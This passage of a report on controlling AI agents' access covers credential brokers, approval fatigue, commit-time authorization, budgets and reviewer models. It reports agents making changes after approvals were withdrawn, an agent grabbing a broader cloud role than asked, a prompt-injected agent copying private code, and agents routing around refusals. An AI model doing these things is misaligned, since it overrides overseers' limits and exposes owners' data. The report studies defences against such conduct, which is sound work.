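On a server or cloud platform, the firm can use workload identity federation to avoid storing a key. The broker checks the platform's signed statement of the agent's identity and gives the agent a first credential that only lets it request access. Google Cloud also ties an agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so a stolen credential won't work elsewhere. That doesn't help if an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection, because the agent is still running in that environment.

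The signed statement identifies the program but not its task. If the broker relied on the agent's description of its task, a hijacked agent could describe one that needs whatever access the attacker wants. The broker should therefore get the task description directly from the incident system or from the person who assigned the work. In elastic least privilege, the issuing system creates the session when the owner starts a task, so an agent can't clear its history by asking for a new session. Any helper agents it starts share that history.

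An agent on an engineer's laptop usually has no platform to confirm its identity, so it starts with her credential. The firm can run the agent in an isolated environment on the laptop, without access to her files and keys, and have her start each task through the broker.

Government guidance mostly agrees on limiting agents' permissions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to extend identity management to agents, so that a firm can track what each one does and who is accountable for it. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that agents never use administrator privileges. Neither document is legally binding.

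Companies that build agents give similar advice. OpenAI's guidance bars agents from some actions and requires a person to reauthorize others. Google argues that an agent's permissions should change with its task and the user's current intent, instead of being fixed at deployment. This advice supports task-based permissions, but each firm must still work out which permissions a task needs, and Noyan's results suggest that software can't yet do this reliably.

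Standards for agent identity are still in development. In the US, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is examining how to apply existing identification and authorization methods to agents. A Chinese national committee is drafting standards for identifying and registering agents and issuing their credentials. The OpenID Foundation, whose standard underlies many "log in with" buttons, argues that an agent should prove both who it is and whom it is acting for, rather than pass as the user. This approach corresponds to delegation tokens in OAuth token exchange.

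OpenAI signs the web requests that its ChatGPT agent sends, so a website can confirm where they came from. The signature doesn't prove that the user wanted a particular request, so the website still has to check the user's permission.

Firms also need a rule for agents that keep working after the person who started them leaves the company. If an engineer starts an overnight job and leaves the firm that evening, the agent's credentials could expire, pass to a colleague or stay valid until the job ends. The example firm could give every agent task a named owner and have the broker stop renewing credentials as soon as the owner's account closes.

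## When AI agents request access routinely

During the replica repair, the broker sent the on-call engineer a request to let an agent enlarge a disk. One such request a night is easy to handle. But if the example firm ran 30 agents, and each needed 20 permissions a day beyond those it started with, the firm would have 600 requests a day to decide, each with a written reason. Agents would need the extra permissions because software can't yet reliably predict what a task will require.

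### What a written reason is worth

Asking engineers to justify their requests works because, in most cases, requests are few, asking takes some effort, the firm can hold the requester to account, and the reason helps the approver decide.

An engineer requesting access has to stop work to type a reason, and the pause can make her reconsider. An AI agent can write a fluent reason in seconds, and it writes equally well about good and bad requests. A well-written reason is therefore not a sign that an agent has thought about the request, though it is some sign that a colleague has.

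The firm also can't discipline an agent. Parkinson and colleagues point out that earlier schemes for rationing access relied on people wanting to avoid an audit, whereas an agent "has no fear of audit". The firm can hold the agent's owner responsible instead. Surapani and colleagues argue that a firm should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people challenge it afterwards, but they find that few documented deployments reliably do all three. Even in a firm that does, the owner answers for setting up the agent, not for requests she never saw. That may make owners more careful about what they delegate, but it doesn't help an approver judge a particular request.

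The agent's stated reason is also weak evidence, because the same model wrote both the request and the reason. Anything that misled the agent, such as a planted instruction or a wrong guess like the PocketOS agent's, can also distort its explanation.

Anthropic built a second model to review the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results its tools returned. Anthropic therefore shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The test set contained only 52 actions, and Anthropic withheld the agent's messages and the tool results together, so it is unclear how much the agent's explanations contributed.

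### The review load

The agents' 600 requests a day would take 20 hours to review at two minutes each, or five hours at 30 seconds each. Before the firm built its tool for restarting replicas, its engineers made 24 requests a month, which took 48 minutes to review. At two minutes each, one day of the agents' requests would take 25 times as long to review as a month of the engineers'.

Agents also work at weekends, so 20 hours of review a day comes to 140 hours a week, or full-time work for three and a half people. Even at 30 seconds per request, review takes 35 hours a week. A request arrives every 2.4 minutes on average, so an on-call engineer who spent two minutes on each would be busy for 50 minutes of every hour, including overnight.

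The firm can shorten the reviews, but it then loses the checks that make them useful. In 30 seconds an approver can read a command but probably can't find out who depends on the database it names. If one request in 200 is harmful, as at the hypothetical firm described earlier, she has to find three harmful requests a day among 597 harmless ones.

The firm should first find out why its agents make 600 requests a day. If 400 of them are for the same few harmless permissions, the agents' starting permissions are too narrow, and the firm can widen them once. Reviewing the other 200 at two minutes each would still take six hours and 40 minutes a day.

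### What the 93% approval rate shows

When Anthropic introduced its reviewing model in March 2026, Claude Code still asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported at the time that users accepted 93% of these prompts.

The figure shows that people seldom refuse, but not that they approve carelessly, because most of the prompts may be for harmless commands. The approvers in the earlier hypothetical firm accepted 97.8% of requests and still stopped half of the harmful ones. Claude Code's users are also developers supervising their own agent, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a second person would approve an agent's access to production.

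A better test is to plant dangerous requests and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

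There are two reasons to expect a low figure for people: Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the reviewing model the default, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The 17% is still informative because it comes from testers who had seen few prompts. Five in six of them missed the command, so fatigue explains only part of the failure, and sparing approvers the routine requests wouldn't be enough to make them good at spotting the bad ones.

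In the same article, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may look harder at a plan because they can judge it, although users probably reject some plans only because they prefer another approach.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is less direct. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. The approval rate for changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. However, the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals,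 and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule that out.

Approval prompts sometimes don't show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

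### When an approval ends before the agent acts

An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a change, and then carry it out. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do if the approval stops being valid before they make the change.

In one experiment, five models each attempted 18 tasks that involved a lasting change to a service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the facts it depended on still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts, such as the version of the record. The agent then got no signal, a notice of what had happened, or a tool for checking the status. Each model had 36 runs under each of these three conditions, because every task was run once with a withdrawn approval and once with a changed fact.

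| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make. Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service blocked some of its runs under a cybersecurity rule.

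The first column overstates how badly the models did, because in 22 of the 36 runs the owner changed something that the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made its own change in eight and Sonnet in nine.

A notice almost completely stopped the three stronger models. Qwen often sent the change together with the preparation, so the notice came too late. The status tool worked only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it in 34 of its 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Even a model that always checks can lose its approval right after checking.

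Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes *commit-time authorization*, in which the service that makes the change checks the approval in the same indivisible step. It verifies that:

- the approval is still live and names this exact change;
- the facts that the approval relied on are still true;
- any earlier steps that it required are complete;
- the request about to run matches the one somebody approved;
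- nobody has cancelled the agent's line of work.

A single approval has to meet every condition on the list. Suppose one approver agrees to a change when a record is at version 7. The record then moves to version 8, and a second approver agrees to the change for that version but later withdraws. The first approval is still active and the second was for the current version, so a service that checked those two conditions separately would accept the change even though no active approval covers version 8.

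He also tested the idea on software releases, where an agent fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. After the agent had read its permission to publish to production, the owner withdrew that permission. When the release service did not check the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, so a firm that judged the agents by their results would have counted every run as a success. When the release service checked the approval, none of the 12 runs reached production. In 11 the agent published to a test copy instead, as the release instructions allowed, and in one it stopped.

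His checker added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorizer given the same evidence. But when 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. Agents that share a configuration file would have to request new approvals, adding to the 600 requests.

The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so the counts don't estimate how often agents do this in real firms. A firm also has to control the service that makes the change to add the check there. The example firm can't add one inside AWS, but its own tools can confirm the approval immediately before they call AWS, which leaves a much shorter gap than a 15-minute credential does.

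### A budget in place of a reason

*Elastic least privilege*, in which agents borrow access and return it early, lets the firm decide most requests without reading the agent's reasons. Parkinson and colleagues set three boundaries for each agent. The *baseline* is the access it holds at rest, without using its budget. The *envelope* is the most it may borrow unless its owner changes the policy. The *ceiling* lists the access, including dangerous combinations, that it may never hold, whatever its budget.

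The agent borrows each permission on a *lease* that ends automatically. While the lease runs, it draws on a budget that refills over time. If the budget reaches zero, the issuing system withdraws everything the agent has borrowed. The price is

cost per minute = closeness to the ceiling × the sum of (power × repetition) over all borrowed permissions.

In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The closeness factor depends on how many of three properties the agent's session has: text written by strangers, private data, and a way to send data out or change things outside. It is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. Under the ceiling, no session may have all three. The repetition factor starts at 1, and each earlier request adds at most 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes.

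The repetition factor raises the price of requests more when they come in a burst than when they are spread out. An agent that makes 20 requests spread evenly over a day pays about 6% extra for each. If it makes one request a minute, the twentieth costs 4.8 times the normal price.

In a worked example, a coding agent's user has 48 private projects and works on two public ones, A and D. The baseline lets the agent read public comments on A and D. The envelope covers reading and changing the code of all 50 projects. The budget holds 600 units and refills at five units a minute.

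At minute 40 the user asks the agent to fix project A, whose automatic build is failing. The agent borrows permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it has found the fault and also borrows permission to write. This raises the rate to 14 units a minute, because the agent could send data out by writing to a public project. After another six minutes it returns both permissions. The repair has used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

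At minute 90, in a new session, the agent starts to summarize the comments on D. One comment contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the agent obeys.

| Minute | What the agent requests | What the issuing system does |
|---|---|---|
| 92 to 99 | Reading one private project after another | Grants eight, while the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
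| 96 | Publishing to D | Refuses, because of the ceiling |
| 100 | Reading a ninth private project | Refers it to the owner, because the budget is too low, and adds the next 21 requests to the same question |
| 110 | Nothing new | Withdraws all eight permissions, because the budget has run out |
| 125 | Publishing to D again | Refuses, because the session has already read private data |
| 130 | Nothing new | Closes the owner's question, which nobody has answered |

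The owner gets one strange request for access to 22 private projects during a task to summarize comments, which is much easier to refuse than 22 separate requests.

This example comes from a short simulation, not a test with real agents, and Parkinson and colleagues chose its numbers to make the behavior visible. The ceiling provided most of the protection. The agent held the eight private projects for between 11 and 18 minutes each, long enough for software to copy them, and only the ban on publishing kept the code private. The budget limits how much an agent can hold and for how long, but a leak can take seconds.

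The guarantees also hold only if every credential the agent can reach comes from the issuing system. A token forgotten in a file, like the one at PocketOS, never expires, and using it doesn't draw on the agent's budget. An attacker could also use up an agent's budget to block its real work, although a budget that ran out during a simple task would alert the firm.

Nobody yet knows whether models will use less of the budget when they see how much each request takes from it. In the earlier experiment, labeling tools by power mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. But the limits hold even if the model ignores the amounts, and requests within the envelope and the budget need no approver.

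### Other ways to decide 600 requests

A person can set limits once, in advance, for a class of agents, for example by allowing them to restart any replica at most once an hour. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven, those shown only the actions a reviewing model passed on blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules beforehand blocked about 40%.

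The rules did badly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the assistant's requests to act beyond its task. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The tasks were everyday ones such as travel and email, and an administrator who writes rules professionally should do better, but the firm still has to write rules that allow or block actions outright.

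An approver can approve one exact change instead of granting the agent a role, but this helps only if the system runs what the approver saw. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 repaired security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product could run something that the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the flaws were in one product, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

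Exact approval doesn't reduce the 20 hours of review. It suits the few requests whose effects the firm couldn't undo. For those requests, the firm can also require a colleague's review, as Amazon now does for production access.

**Automatic rules with sampling.** Suppose rules based on facts in the firm's own systems decide 580 of the 600 requests, and people decide the other 20. People then check one in 20 of the automatic decisions, or 29 a day. At two minutes each, the 49 reviews take 98 minutes a day.

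A random 5% sample of decisions has a 5% chance of including any one bad decision. If a faulty rule makes the same mistake 20 times in a day, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find faulty rules but is unlikely to prevent a single disaster, which is another reason to keep irreversible actions out of the rules.

Anthropic uses a separate model to review agents' actions. It runs a quick check on each action that could do real damage and closely examines only those the check flags. In Anthropic's tests on its own data, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 real overreaching ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had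 agreed to the action. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work had not agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

The reviewer has also caught a request similar to those at the example firm. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer compared the role with the request, a check that software can repeat 600 times a day without fatigue, and blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the person had asked for.

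If the 0.4% rate held at the example firm, the reviewer would wrongly block two or three of the 600 requests a day. If three requests a day were harmful and the reviewer missed 17% of them, one would get through about every two days. These rates come from coding work at another company, so the firm would have to measure its own by planting test requests, as it can with its access reviews. An attacker can also practise against a reviewer. Anthropic reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

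Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, unless people are more careful with their own live systems, which the study didn't measure.

| Method | Reviewers' time for 600 requests a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits approved in advance | Little, once the limits exist | People avoid choosing firm limits |
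| Approval of the exact effect | 20 hours | Attention fades |
| Automatic rules with sampling | 98 minutes | A sample usually misses a single bad decision |
| Separate model as reviewer | Only what the model passes on | It misses some overreach |
| Elastic budget | Only what exceeds the budget | Nobody has tested it |

The example firm can set limits in advance to cover common harmless requests and have a model check the rest against the task. A person then needs to approve only irreversible changes.

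### Why temporary access still helps

A credential that lasts 15 minutes expires whether the agent's reason for requesting it was sound or invented. If the 30 agents held a permission permanently, they would have 720 privilege-hours a day. If each of the 600 daily requests led to a 15-minute grant, they would have 150, a 79% reduction even if nobody reviewed the reasons.

Short-lived credentials protect well against someone who steals one from an agent, but less well against someone who hijacks the agent, because a hijacked agent can request access again every 15 minutes. Each request still has to go through the broker, where limits on the task and the number of requests apply.

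Agents are in some ways easier to put through a request process than people. An engineer who waits an hour for approval loses an hour of work and may look for a way around the process. An agent with no urgent task can wait until morning, when one person can decide 25 similar requests together. The firm shouldn't let it keep other access while it waits. Urgent repairs during an outage can't wait, so they still need a rule that approves them at once.

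Agents also leave better records, since every request and action can pass through a broker that logs it. Investigators can work from those logs instead of anyone's memory, and they shouldn't rely on the agent's own summary.

How agents respond to refusal is less clear. In the release tests they mostly switched to the permitted alternative, but the instructions had told them about it. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) reports that one software practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Claude Code's reviewer tells the agent to look for a safer path instead of working around a block, and hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The example firm could use a similar limit, but the broker can count only the requests that reach it. If an agent finds an old administrator token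 after its first refusal, it could use that token without making another request to the broker.
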